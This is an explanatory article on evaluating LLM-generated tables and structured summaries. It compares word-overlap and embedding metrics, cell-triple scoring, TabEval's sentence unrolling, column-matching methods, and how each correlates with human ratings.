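# Scoring LLM-generated tables and other structured summaries: text similarity compared with question-answering probes

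## Structured summaries and the two ways of scoring them

A structured summary arranges information from one or more source documents in a fixed form, such as a table that compares research papers, a conference poster, a box score drawn from a match report, or a graph of linked facts. Language models now produce all of these. When there are several systems and a thousand tables to compare, most of the evaluation has to be automated.

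The table is the simplest structured summary, and most of the vocabulary comes from it. Newman, Lee and colleagues (2024), who collected tables from the literature reviews of published papers, call the set of columns the *schema*. Each column is an aspect on which the table compares papers, each row is one paper, and each entry is a *cell value*. In a table of video datasets, "task" might be a column and "classification" a value under it. A system that builds such a table can fail when it chooses the columns or when it then fills the cells.

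Scoring usually starts from a *reference*. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, define this as a text that can count as correct, for instance because a person wrote or validated it. The output being tested is the *candidate*. The score measures how similar the candidate is to the reference, and this similarity is used as a proxy for quality. This is risky because the same information can be worded in many equally good ways, and a single reference contains only one of them.

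People could rate every candidate instead, and researchers generally find human ratings more convincing than computed ones, but rating by hand takes a lot of work. The benchmark by Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) has 1,957 literature-review tables, so rating the output of five models would mean reading almost ten thousand tables. The raters would have to understand computer science papers, and every new model would need another round of rating. The errors they need to find can also be very small. Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues (2025) point out in *TabXEval* that one wrong cell in a budget forecast or a patient dashboard can lead to a costly restatement or a clinical mistake.

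### Scores built on words and embeddings

Most text-similarity scores count matches between candidate and reference and then divide. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's items that match something in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's items that turn up in the candidate. A very short candidate can reach high precision and a very long one high recall, so researchers usually combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

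F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If each item in either text can be matched at most once, F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in the two texts.

The scores differ in the items they compare and how they test for a match. *Exact match* gives 1 if two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. ROUGE, the usual score for prose summaries, counts n-grams (runs of n consecutive words), so ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE began as a recall measure, though many papers now report its F1. chrF counts short runs of characters in the same way, so "video" and "videos" overlap heavily even though they are different words.

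Counting strings goes wrong on paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give a neat case with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two word-matching scores from machine translation, both rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". The remedy is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two embeddings u and v:

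cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

BERTScore applies this token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A language model such as BERT turns each token into an embedding that also depends on the words around it. Each reference token xᵢ then pairs with whichever candidate token yⱼ is most similar to it, and recall is the average over the m reference tokens:

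BERTScore recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision uses the same procedure from the candidate's side, and F1 combines the two as before. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that sets the average score of randomly paired sentences to zero. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing the rankings.

### A wrong table that outscores a right one

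In an invented example, a reference table describes two video datasets, Alpha and Beta. One candidate table, R, keeps every value but renames two columns. The other, S, keeps the headings but swaps the two datasets' sizes.

| Table | Headings | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Dataset, Size, Task | Alpha, 585, quality | Beta, 1200, recognition |
| Candidate R | Dataset, Number of videos, Purpose | Alpha, 585, quality | Beta, 1200, recognition |
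| Candidate S | Dataset, Size, Task | Alpha, 1200, quality | Beta, 585, recognition |

R is a good table. S is wrong about the size of both datasets.

Word overlap is measured on each table written out as a string. The reference has nine words. R has eleven and shares seven of them with the reference, which gives a precision of 7/11, a recall of 7/9 and an F1 of 14/20, or 0.70. S contains exactly the same nine words as the reference, so its F1 is 1.00.

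A stricter method keeps the structure and compares triples of the form (row, column, value), with the dataset's name identifying the row. The reference has four triples: (Alpha, Size, 585), (Alpha, Task, quality), (Beta, Size, 1200) and (Beta, Task, recognition). Every triple in R contains a renamed heading, so R scores 0 of 4 under exact match. S gets both Task triples right and scores 2 of 4. Like the looser method, this one incorrectly ranks S above R.

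Scores that are sensitive to word order do not settle the matter either:

| Score | Candidate R | Candidate S |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L F1, tables written out row by row | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-2 F1, row by row | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-2 F1, column by column | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Exact match on triples | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

ROUGE-2 puts R narrowly ahead when the tables are written into the string row by row, but behind when they are written column by column. The content is the same either way, so the one favourable result in the list depends on the order in which the cells are written.

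S gets a perfect score because the table is flattened into text. A cell's meaning depends on its row and column, which a bag of words doesn't record. R scores zero because matching requires identical wording. Renaming a heading makes every cell beneath it fail to match, so in a table of fifty datasets, R's two new headings would lose a hundred triples.

Embeddings relax the demand for identical wording but do little to detect misplaced values. BERTScore still compares flattened strings, so each of the swapped numbers in S can match the same number in the reference. Pancholi and colleagues criticize BERTScore for missing column swaps, and they criticize exact match for failing when a system reorders or merges columns. Embeddings don't fully solve the wording problem either. Wang and colleagues object that fixed, pre-trained embeddings struggle with differences that depend on context.

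The example simplifies a real pair of tables that Newman and colleagues printed. The reference heading "Task" became "Intended Application" in the generated table, and a size of 1,133,158 became "1 million YouTube videos", so in practice both headings and values can differ from the reference. Text-similarity scores such as ROUGE-L and BERTScore also agreed only weakly with experts' rankings in *TabReX* (2025), which compared them on tables that models had generated from texts on finance, healthcare and sports.

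### Asking questions instead

A *question probe* is a question written from one text and answered from another, to test whether the second contains the same information. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) describes a scheme for prose in which one model writes questions with known answers from the reference, a second model answers them from the candidate alone, and the score is the proportion it gets right. A competent answerer asked how large Alpha is would find 585 in candidate R, whatever the heading, and 1200 in candidate S. The method depends on two more models. Ito and colleagues say that it needs good questions and a capable answering system to succeed, and neither is guaranteed. Differences in wording can also still affect the score on a smaller scale, because Deutsch and colleagues checked the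 answers with exact match and word-level F1. Yes-or-no questions, which Wang and colleagues used for tables, avoid this problem.

### Testing a score against human judgment

Researchers test a score by having people rate a set of outputs and computing how closely the score follows the ratings. Pearson's r measures how close the relationship between scores and ratings is to a straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's tau is the share of output pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three range from −1 to 1. If the raters order three outputs A, B, C and the score orders them A, C, B, two of the three pairs agree, so tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.5.

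The correlation also depends on the level at which it is calculated. A *system-level* correlation averages each system's scores over all its outputs and then compares systems. A *summary-level* correlation compares the candidates for each input separately and then averages the results. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, found much lower correlations at the summary level than at the system level. A score that is adequate for picking the better system may therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular table is right.

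### Resemblance, shared information and usefulness

A correlation also means little unless one knows what the raters were judging. A score might measure *resemblance* (how much the candidate looks like the reference), *shared information* (how much of the reference's information the candidate also gives), or *usefulness* (how well the candidate serves someone with a task to do). Candidate S resembles its reference almost perfectly but shares only part of its information, whereas Candidate R shares almost all of the information but resembles its reference only partly.

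For prose summaries, Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, measured how much of the ROUGE-1 and BERTScore scores reflects shared information. They treated both metrics as sets of links between words in the candidate and words in the reference. They then compared these links with Pyramid Method annotations of the same news summaries, in which experts mark every unit of content and note where it recurs. On average, only 25% of the ROUGE score and 15% of BERTScore came from links between words that belonged to the same unit of content. The ROUGE figure is an upper estimate, because when the words could be linked in several ways, they chose the one that gave the highest share. A second analysis sorted the links by grammar. On one of the datasets, matches between words that indicate the topic accounted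 for about 70% of the ROUGE score, while matches between whole combinations of a verb with its subject or object accounted for 2.2% (the categories overlap). Deutsch and Roth conclude that both scores mostly measure whether two summaries are about the same topic. The problem is probably worse for tables, since a candidate on the right topic will tend to repeat the row names and many of the headings whatever it puts in the cells.

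Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, had a language model lengthen reference summaries without adding information and, in a separate test, condense them without losing any. A score that measures shared information should have stayed roughly level, but ROUGE and BERTScore fell steadily in both tests.

Usefulness is harder to measure. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) separates *intrinsic* evaluation, which rates properties such as fluency or informativeness, from *extrinsic* evaluation, which tests how well a summary works when someone uses it for a task. It says intrinsic evaluation is more popular because extrinsic evaluation is expensive. Pu and colleagues ran an extrinsic evaluation. They gave graduate students either news articles or summaries of them, and recorded how quickly and accurately the students answered questions, assigned topic tags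 or judged how similar two articles were. Summaries cut the time by 42% to 62%, depending on the task. ROUGE-1 tracked success at question answering very closely, with a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.98 when the questions came from the reference summaries, but the correlation for topic tagging was only 0.56. These correlations rest on eight summarization systems, so the exact values deserve little weight. The contrast between tasks is more informative, and it means that usefulness here is not a single quantity that a score could capture. The systems' rankings support this, since GPT-3's summaries came second for tagging and second to last for question answering.

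Automatic scores agree even less with readers' judgments when readers bring their own needs. Cachola and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates, who typed in questions from their own work and chose between competing summaries of the papers that a search returned. Over 420 comparisons, agreement between automatic scores and readers' choices ranged from −0.18 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance. Scores that need a reference were at a disadvantage because no human-written summaries existed for these questions, so the titles of the retrieved papers were used instead. Language models that judged the summaries directly did not need a reference, but they did no better. SummaQA, which scores a summary by question answering, had the highest value, 0.17, which is still only slight agreement.

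Generated tables are hard to score when they include a good column that the reference lacks. Newman and colleagues asked people to rate generated columns on a five-point scale without telling them which ones matched the human-made table. The matching columns did not get significantly higher ratings for usefulness. When the model had seen the reference table's caption and the passages that discuss it, matching columns averaged 3.70 and the others averaged 4.07. A question probe written from the reference would give those extra columns no more credit than ROUGE does.

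## Cell-by-cell similarity scores for tables written from text

Text-to-table generation produces one or more tables of the facts in a passage. *Text-to-Table* (Wu, Zhang and Li, 2021) introduced the task as a form of information extraction, and later papers adopted its scoring method. One of its examples is a report of a Christmas Day basketball game between Boston and New York. The correct output is a small table of team assists and a larger table with a row for each player, in which Al Horford has 15 points, 7 rebounds and 5 assists.

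Wu and colleagues needed texts paired with tables, so they reversed four existing datasets built for describing tables in words. RotoWire has basketball reports with team and player statistics, WikiBio has the introductions of Wikipedia biographies with their infoboxes, WikiTableText has short descriptions of Wikipedia tables, and E2E has descriptions of restaurants. They removed from each table whatever the text did not mention. RotoWire's player tables average about seven rows and nine columns, and more than half of their cells are empty. Tables in the other three datasets are much simpler, with only a column of labels, such as "birth date", and a column of values.

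### Tuples and triples

To score a table, Wu and colleagues turn each cell of a player table into a triple such as (Al Horford, Points, 15), and each line of an infobox into a tuple such as (occupation, farmer). They drop empty cells and ignore the order of rows and columns. Each item then pairs with whichever item in the other table is most similar to it. If C is the candidate's set of triples and G is the reference's set:

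precision = (1/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} max_{g∈G} sim(c, g)

recall = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} max_{c∈C} sim(c, g)

The final figure is the average F1 over all tables. The function sim can be exact match, chrF or the rescaled version of BERTScore, and for a cell it is a product:

sim(c, g) = similarity of the headings × similarity of the values

The product keeps a model from earning full credit for a correct number in the wrong column.

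With exact match, both factors are 0 or 1, which is why candidate R, the good table with renamed headings, scored 0 earlier. The softer scores give partial credit. Suppose BERTScore rates "Number of videos" and "Size" as 0.4 similar. Alpha's size of 585 then scores 0.4 instead of 1, although it is correct. Candidate S, with its two sizes swapped, also gets partial credit. Its triple (Alpha, Size, 1200) can match either the reference triple with the same headings but a different number or the one with the same number but Beta's name, and the formula uses the higher score.

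Partial credit makes more sense for names than for numbers. chrF counts shared characters, so if the correct value is 10, an answer of 1 scores higher than an answer of 9. In *Map&Make*, Ahuja, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) used exact match, chrF and BERTScore for basketball reports. They considered chrF and BERTScore unsuitable for LiveSum, a dataset that requires the model to count events such as shots and fouls in a football commentary. For LiveSum, they measured the share of wrong cells and how far each count was from the correct one.

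BERTScore has a similar problem. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it on financial sentences that differed only in a number. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.964 against the same sentence with 3.56% and 0.976 against the one with 40%, so the tenfold error scored higher than the small difference. They attribute this to how BERT handles numbers. It splits 3.56 into separate tokens for the 3, the point and the 56, while 4 matches easily with 40 because they share a digit.

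In a larger test, Huang and colleagues took two unrelated sentences, changed a number in each, and checked whether BERTScore gave the higher similarity to the smaller change. With edits such as shifting a date or multiplying a figure by ten, it did so 48% of the time, which is about chance. When the same kinds of edit were made to a single sentence, it ranked the nearest variant above the farthest in 83% of cases. Each edited sentence shares every word with its original except the number, which raises the raw scores. Wu and colleagues compare the values separately and rescale the scores, so a wrong cell will not usually get 0.97, but the problem with splitting numbers remains.

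### Turning a table into sentences

Ramu, Garimella and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Is This a Bad Table?*, argue that scoring each cell by itself is the deeper fault. Their alternative, TabEval, rewrites both tables as lists of plain sentences and checks whether the sentences agree.

A large language model does the rewriting, which is called unrolling. The model receives the table with its caption and identifies the rows and column headings. It then looks for a *primary key*, a column (or several together) whose values identify each row. For each remaining column, it writes a sentence that joins the key to the value in that column. If there is no key, it joins whichever two columns make the most sense together.

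The prompt includes an athlete's results as an example. From the row for the 1966 European Indoor Games, the model should write one sentence saying that the Games were in Dortmund, another saying that the athlete came first, and so on. The prompt also shows a bad example, a sentence that combines the position and the venue. Ramu and colleagues want *atomic* statements, which cannot be split into smaller meaningful statements, so that an error in one cell affects as few statements as possible. The model must also list the row that supports each statement, to guard against making things up.

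A second, smaller model then compares the statements. This is a version of RoBERTa trained on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It gives an entailment score to each pairing of a candidate statement pᵢ with a reference statement gⱼ. For N candidate statements and M reference statements:

precision = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ score(pᵢ, gⱼ)

recall = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ score(pᵢ, gⱼ)

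These formulas have the same form as Wu's, but TabEval compares whole statements and tests whether one follows from the other, while Wu's method multiplies the similarities of separate fragments.

If both steps work perfectly, the method ranks the two invented candidates correctly. R unrolls into four statements that all follow from the reference, so it scores 1. S has two correct statements about tasks and two false ones about sizes, so it scores about 0.5. But R's score depends on the language model's wording. The model has to turn "Size" in one table and "Number of videos" in the other into sentences that RoBERTa treats as equivalent, which is easier if the caption makes clear that the tables are about video datasets.

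Ramu and colleagues audited the unrolling step. Three annotators rated the statements GPT-4 had written for 120 tables, about 15 per table, on a five-point scale. The averages were 4.67 for correctness and 4.87 for coverage of the table, with high agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 on each). Two annotators both accepted 97.3% of the statements as atomic and found all of them meaningful. This is good evidence for unrolling with GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 and LLaMA produced more hallucinations in early trials. Ramu and colleagues report no similar audit of the entailment scores, so errors in those scores would show up only in the final correlations with human ratings.

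### The test against human ratings

For that test they used RotoWire, WikiBio, WikiTableText and DescToTTo, a new dataset they created. DescToTTo has 1,250 Wikipedia tables on topics such as sport, politics and entertainment, each with a description that a freelance writer wrote for the study. One description gives the length, depth and capacity of seven cargo berths at the port of Cirebon. A model that builds a table from this text has to choose its own headings, and "Length", "Quay length" and "Quay length (m)" would all be acceptable. RotoWire allows much less variation in headings because its tables use a fixed set of statistics.

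Four systems generated the tables. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 used a prompt with ten examples. The other two were trained on text-table pairs. One was a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the other was Wu and colleagues' system, built on an older language model, BART.

Three raters scored the results from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and overall quality. The paper reports a sample of 1,000 test tables, 250 from each dataset. The rating form showed four generated tables beside each reference, so the number of outputs rated may have been four times that. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62 for completeness, 0.60 for correctness and 0.55 for overall quality, which is moderate agreement. Raters were asked to compare each table with the reference and to mark it down for unnecessary information. The ratings therefore measure shared information more than usefulness, though the overall rating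 also covered how easy the table was to understand.

The next table gives some of the Pearson correlations between each score's F1 and the overall rating. The TabEval figures come from unrolling with Claude 3 Opus; unrolling with GPT-4 gave nearly the same figures.

| Generator and dataset | Exact match | chrF | BERTScore | TabEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DescToTTo | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
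| GPT-4, RotoWire | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, WikiBio | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, WikiTableText | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-2, DescToTTo | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-2, WikiBio | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

For GPT-4's tables on DescToTTo, all three similarity scores barely correlate with the ratings. BERTScore has the highest correlation, 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. On WikiBio, BERTScore does nearly as well as TabEval, and slightly better for the BART system's tables (0.65 against 0.64). Ramu and colleagues explain that WikiBio's tables are lists of labels and values that a model can mostly copy from the text, so there is little context for a cell-by-cell score to miss.

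The contrast on DescToTTo is weaker in the separate ratings. For completeness, BERTScore's recall reached a correlation of 0.37 on GPT-4's tables, close to TabEval's 0.41. Tables with missing information usually lacked whole rows, which counting triples detects well enough. The gap was wider for correctness, with 0.21 for BERTScore and 0.35 for TabEval. In one of the paper's examples, a table with wrong values got nearly 100% from BERTScore on precision, recall and F1.

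TabEval's modest correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ratings, which is too little to trust the score on any particular table. Disagreement among the raters limits how high any correlation can go, but it probably doesn't fully explain this result, since the same procedure gave 0.62 on WikiBio. TabEval's advantage over BERTScore is also uncertain. In the later tests in *TabReX*, it was ahead on deliberately edited tables (0.49 against 0.36) but not on tables that models had generated (0.25 against 0.26).

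### A ranking that depends on the score

Most people who use these scores want to know which system is best. On DescToTTo, BERTScore and TabEval give different answers:

| System | DescToTTo, BERTScore | DescToTTo, TabEval | RotoWire, BERTScore | RotoWire, TabEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.8 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-2 | 63.0 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 78.4 |
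| Wu's BART system | 46.2 | 46.2 | 89.8 | 80.1 |

On DescToTTo, BERTScore ranks both trained systems above both GPT models, and TabEval ranks them below. LLaMA-2 is first on BERTScore, 21 points ahead of GPT-4, but 12 points behind GPT-4 on TabEval, where GPT-4 is first. The two metrics put the GPT models in the same order and the trained systems in the same order, but they reverse the other four pairs, so Kendall's tau between the rankings is −0.33.

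On RotoWire, the systems rank in the same order on BERTScore and TabEval, but the best and worst systems are 32 points apart on BERTScore and 3 points apart on TabEval.

Differences in training explain much of this. A model trained on a thousand DescToTTo tables learns which headings their makers tended to use, and Wu's formula multiplies the similarity of each cell's value by the similarity of its headings. GPT-4 had only ten examples and often worded its headings differently. Ramu and colleagues found that its tables were still often accurate, and they call the low similarity scores misleading for anyone choosing a model.

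That conclusion is plausible, but the paper could have supported it more directly. It calculates each correlation within one system's outputs and doesn't report each system's average human rating. The correlations show that TabEval is the better guide to which of GPT-4's tables are good, but they don't establish that the raters preferred GPT-4's tables to LLaMA-2's.

A result in *Map&Make* also suggests that exact-match scores are higher when a model is familiar with the reference's style. Ahuja and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 write RotoWire tables using a standard step-by-step prompt. Without an example in the prompt, 52% of the reference's row headings had an exact match in the output. With one example, 92% did. The row headings are just player and team names, which language models extract easily, so the example presumably helped mostly by showing Gemini how to write them, such as "Knicks"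 rather than "New York Knicks".

### Where matching cells works

All of these systems are now old, but the scores still have advantages. Exact match and chrF run in moments on an ordinary computer and return the same number every time. BERTScore needs only a small model. TabEval needs a large language model to unroll each candidate, and then about 225 entailment comparisons for a pair of tables with 15 statements each. Ramu and colleagues acknowledge the expense. TabEval's result may also change if the provider replaces the model that does the unrolling.

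Similarity scores work best when the headings are fixed in advance. Rajmohan C, Harne and Agarwal (2025), in *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement*, gave their model the row and column headings for each RotoWire table, so it only had to fill in the values. They recommend exact match as the main measure for this setting. They report BERTScore only for consistency with earlier work, because it is less suited to tables of numbers.

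Companies that extract data from business documents work under similar conditions, since the customer specifies the fields. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for this task, uses exact match as its primary score. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same approach to 370 documents, including fund holdings, invoices and tax forms. Its scoring program pairs each extracted record with the most similar record in the reference, so that order doesn't matter, and converts dates to a single format. It then requires nearly every field to match exactly, with no tolerance for small numerical differences and no language model as judge. These simple rules were enough to expose a serious failure on long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than fifty, where models often stop before the end of a long list. The benchmark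 comes from LlamaIndex, whose own product ranks first on it, so it helps that outsiders can rerun the scoring and get the same numbers.

Some values are hard to compare even when the headings are fixed. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), who published a different benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, give the example of a credit agreement. Its ID has to match exactly, but the loan amount can differ slightly through rounding, and "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower. Exact match would be too strict for the name, while a looser text comparison could accept a wrong ID. They therefore write a test for each field into the schema, with equality for IDs, a margin for amounts and a language model's judgment for names.

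*Beyond String Matching* (2026) gives some idea of how well simple scores can do when the output should copy the reference. It covers table extraction from PDF files, where the correct headings and values are already on the page. Three people rated each of 518 pairs of tables. Rule-based scores reached Pearson correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 with the ratings, far above any that exact match reached in the tests by Ramu and colleagues. Even so, the weakest of the language models that judged the same pairs reached 0.76. The two studies used different raters and tables, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that these scores do better the less freedom the system has.

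Comparing a candidate table with a reference also requires the reference to be correct, and RotoWire's often are not. Ahuja and colleagues checked every table in its test set of 728 reports by hand. In the player tables, they found 7,310 cells with content the report did not support and 1,752 cases of missing information. A model that extracts the report's information correctly loses points for each error, and a model trained on similar tables may learn to reproduce the errors. Ahuja and colleagues released a corrected version.

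The corrected tables still contain only statistics from the game itself. *Map&Make* also extracts facts such as injuries and winning streaks, and it loses precision for each of these extra columns even when the report supports them. TabEval has the same problem, because a statement about an injury cannot follow from a reference that never mentions one. With GPT-4o and one example in the prompt, the three-step version of *Map&Make* had a TabEval precision of 49 on team tables, compared with 80 for ordinary step-by-step prompting. But when Ahuja and colleagues had a language model write questions from the match reports, the *Map&Make* tables contained the answers to 80% of them, compared with 41% for the tables from step-by-step prompting.

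## Matching the columns of literature-review tables by embedding similarity

Two researchers building a literature-review table from the same papers might choose quite different columns, so these tables are harder to evaluate than box scores. Newman and colleagues assembled the main collection of these tables, ArxivDIGESTables, and developed a score for the columns a model proposes.

They extracted roughly 2.5 million tables from about 800,000 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between April 2007 and November 2023. They kept the tables in which each row is a cited paper and each column is a point of comparison. They removed columns with formulas or decimal numbers, since these tend to report experiments whose results a model could not find in the cited papers. This left 2,228 tables with 7,542 papers, 7,634 columns and 43,905 cells. The median table has three papers and three columns,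 and 1,985 of the tables come from computer science. Each table comes with its caption and the sentences in the source paper that refer to it.

### Finding the same column under another name

In the pair of tables about video datasets mentioned earlier, the reference's "Task" column corresponds to the generated table's "Intended Application" column. If a scoring program misses this match, it can't compare any of the cells in that column, as with candidate R's renamed headings. A program could also wrongly match the reference's "Annotations" column, which contains numbers such as 114 and 240, with the generated table's "Annotation method" column, which describes how people rated the videos. These names are much more alike than "Task" and "Intended Application", but the columns hold different information.

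Newman and colleagues treat this as a matching problem. They want a function f that takes a generated column a and a reference column b, and a threshold t, such that

f(a, b) > t exactly when people would agree that a and b convey the same information.

They build f in two steps. The first step turns each column into a piece of text, and they tried three ways of doing this:

- the column's name alone
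- the name followed by all the values in the column
- a description that a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, writes after reading the name and the values

The description helps clarify the shorthand that researchers use in tables. For example, "VQA" often stands for visual question answering, but in the video table it means video quality assessment, which a full description would make clear.

The second step compares the two texts using one of four scorers. The simplest is exact match. The second, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number that occur in either, ignoring common words such as "the". The third is the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, each of which represents a whole text instead of a single token. The fourth is Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which reads both tables and lists the columns that match.

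The measured quality of a system depends heavily on these choices. Newman and colleagues computed recall, the share of reference columns with a match in the generated table, on a quarter of the collection. Exact match found very few matches, Llama 3 found the most, and the other combinations fell in between. The generated tables were the same throughout, so the same model could have poor or good recall depending only on the scorer.

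People then checked the matches for about 50 tables. Only 37% of Llama 3's matches were completely correct, and 55% were at least partly correct. Llama 3 matched far too many columns, even though its prompt included an instruction that most columns would have no match and half of the ten examples in the prompt had none.

The best combination, which Newman and colleagues call DecontextEval, used written descriptions, sentence embeddings and a threshold of 0.7. Its precision was 70% counting only complete matches and 85% including partial ones, so about 15% of its matches were wrong. Both precision figures are probably a little high, because Newman and colleagues used the same 50 or so tables to choose the setting and to measure it. They also checked only the matches each method made, so they have no estimate of how many true matches DecontextEval missed. Without that estimate, nobody can use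 its recall to calculate the share of columns a model recovered.

DecontextEval is better suited to comparing prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B had to produce as many columns as the reference, so they couldn't raise their recall by proposing dozens. Both did worst when given only titles and abstracts, or those plus the caption, and best with either the sentences that discuss the table or five example tables. Even then, they missed many of the reference columns.

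### Scoring the cells separately

Newman and colleagues gave the model the reference table's column headings and asked it only to fill in the values, so that errors in column matching would not affect the cell scores. They then compared each reference cell with its generated counterpart using the same scorers, except Llama 3, which they left out because of its low precision.

The automatic scores suggested that a model did no better at filling cells when it also saw the caption and the passages about the table. People reached a different conclusion. Two annotators compared generated and reference values in 30 tables and sorted each pair into complete, partial or no match:

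| What the model saw | Complete | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 21% | 23% | 56% |
| Headings and caption | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| Headings, caption and passages | 23% | 32% | 46% |

The extra context barely changed the share of complete matches but significantly raised the share of partial ones. A partial match might be a list with one item missing, or "graph neural networks" where the reference names a particular type. Many of the matches that people accepted shared no words. For example, one table had "X" where the other had "No", and "Yes" under "sensors deployed" should match a phrase about sensors that monitor air quality. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of these cases were difficult for people too.

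Scoring the cells this way makes the result easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how good a complete generated table is. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that includes 100 of these tables, drops the two-part scoring for this reason. Once a system has the reference headings, filling a cell amounts to answering a question about a single paper. Separate scoring also requires every system to work in two stages, which some do not. *AstaBench* instead follows the TabEval approach. GPT-4o unrolls the generated table and judges what share of the reference's statements follow from it. The best system in 2025 reached about 43%. This approach avoids matching columns, but it measures only recall, so extra columns don't affect a system's score, whether they are useful or not.

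### Good columns that the reference lacks

In the study of extra columns mentioned earlier, annotators rated each column for specificity (whether it suited the papers in the table or would fit any set of papers) and insight, as well as usefulness. They saw the generated table and the papers' titles, and were told to ignore the cell values.

| Average rating | With caption and passages: matching | With caption and passages: extra | Titles and abstracts only: matching | Titles and abstracts only: extra |
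|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 4.07 | 3.92 | 3.73 |
| Specificity | 2.88 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.75 |
| Insight | 1.86 | 1.93 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Sample size | 102 | 208 | 64 | 283 |

Matching columns were not rated significantly higher than extra columns for usefulness, specificity or insight. With the caption and passages, the extra columns averaged slightly higher on all three scales. Without that context, the matching columns were slightly ahead. Most of the sampled columns were extra, so a score that counts only matches ignores most of what the models proposed.

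This is good evidence that a column that doesn't match the reference isn't necessarily bad, but it doesn't prove that the two groups are equally good. The annotators agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56), and the usefulness ratings for matching columns varied widely, which makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect. The annotators also didn't know what the original author wanted the table for. "Evaluation metric" is a reasonable column for comparing four video datasets, but it may not help an author whose argument is about their size.

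Some extra columns are clearly poor. One generated table had the columns "Hate Speech Dataset" and "Misinformation Dataset", each of which applied to only one of its papers. DecontextEval would give no credit to these columns or to a useful new one.

A generated table can contain the right information but have different columns from the reference table. One reference table has separate columns for images, text, tags, video, audio and 3D models, with ticks for the types each dataset contains. The generated table lists these types in a single column called "Data Types". A reader could learn much the same from either table, but a method that compares columns in pairs has no good way to give one column credit for matching six.

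A single reference therefore can't define the right schema, because it records what one author chose for one paper. Recall measures how well a model guessed that choice. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from the ratings in their survey of benchmarks. They conclude that recovering the reference and being useful are separate properties, and that evaluations should look at both.

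### Telling the model what the table is for

Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Setting The Table with Intent*, keep the single reference table but try to make guessing its columns fairer. They argue that the best schema depends on the table's *intent*, the question its author wanted it to answer. In their example, a model that sees only a set of graph theory papers compares their algorithms, which is sensible, but the author's table was about the data the papers used. If the model knows the intent, choosing algorithms becomes a mistake instead of a legitimate alternative.

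Authors rarely write down their intent for a table. Captions are often too brief to convey it, and the passages that discuss a table can reveal its columns. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to write the intents. They gave it each table in ArxivDIGESTables, along with the caption, the passages, and the papers' titles and abstracts, and had it write five open-ended questions that the table might answer. A language model then chose the best of the five.

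To check that choice, annotators ranked the five questions for 30 tables, with three rankings per table. Their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the model's ratings. So the model is reasonably good at picking the question people would pick, but the check can't show whether any of the five is what the author had in mind. *ScheMatiQ* (2026), a later system, avoids guessing the question by starting from a researcher's own, and it lets experts revise the columns.

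### Scoring at every threshold

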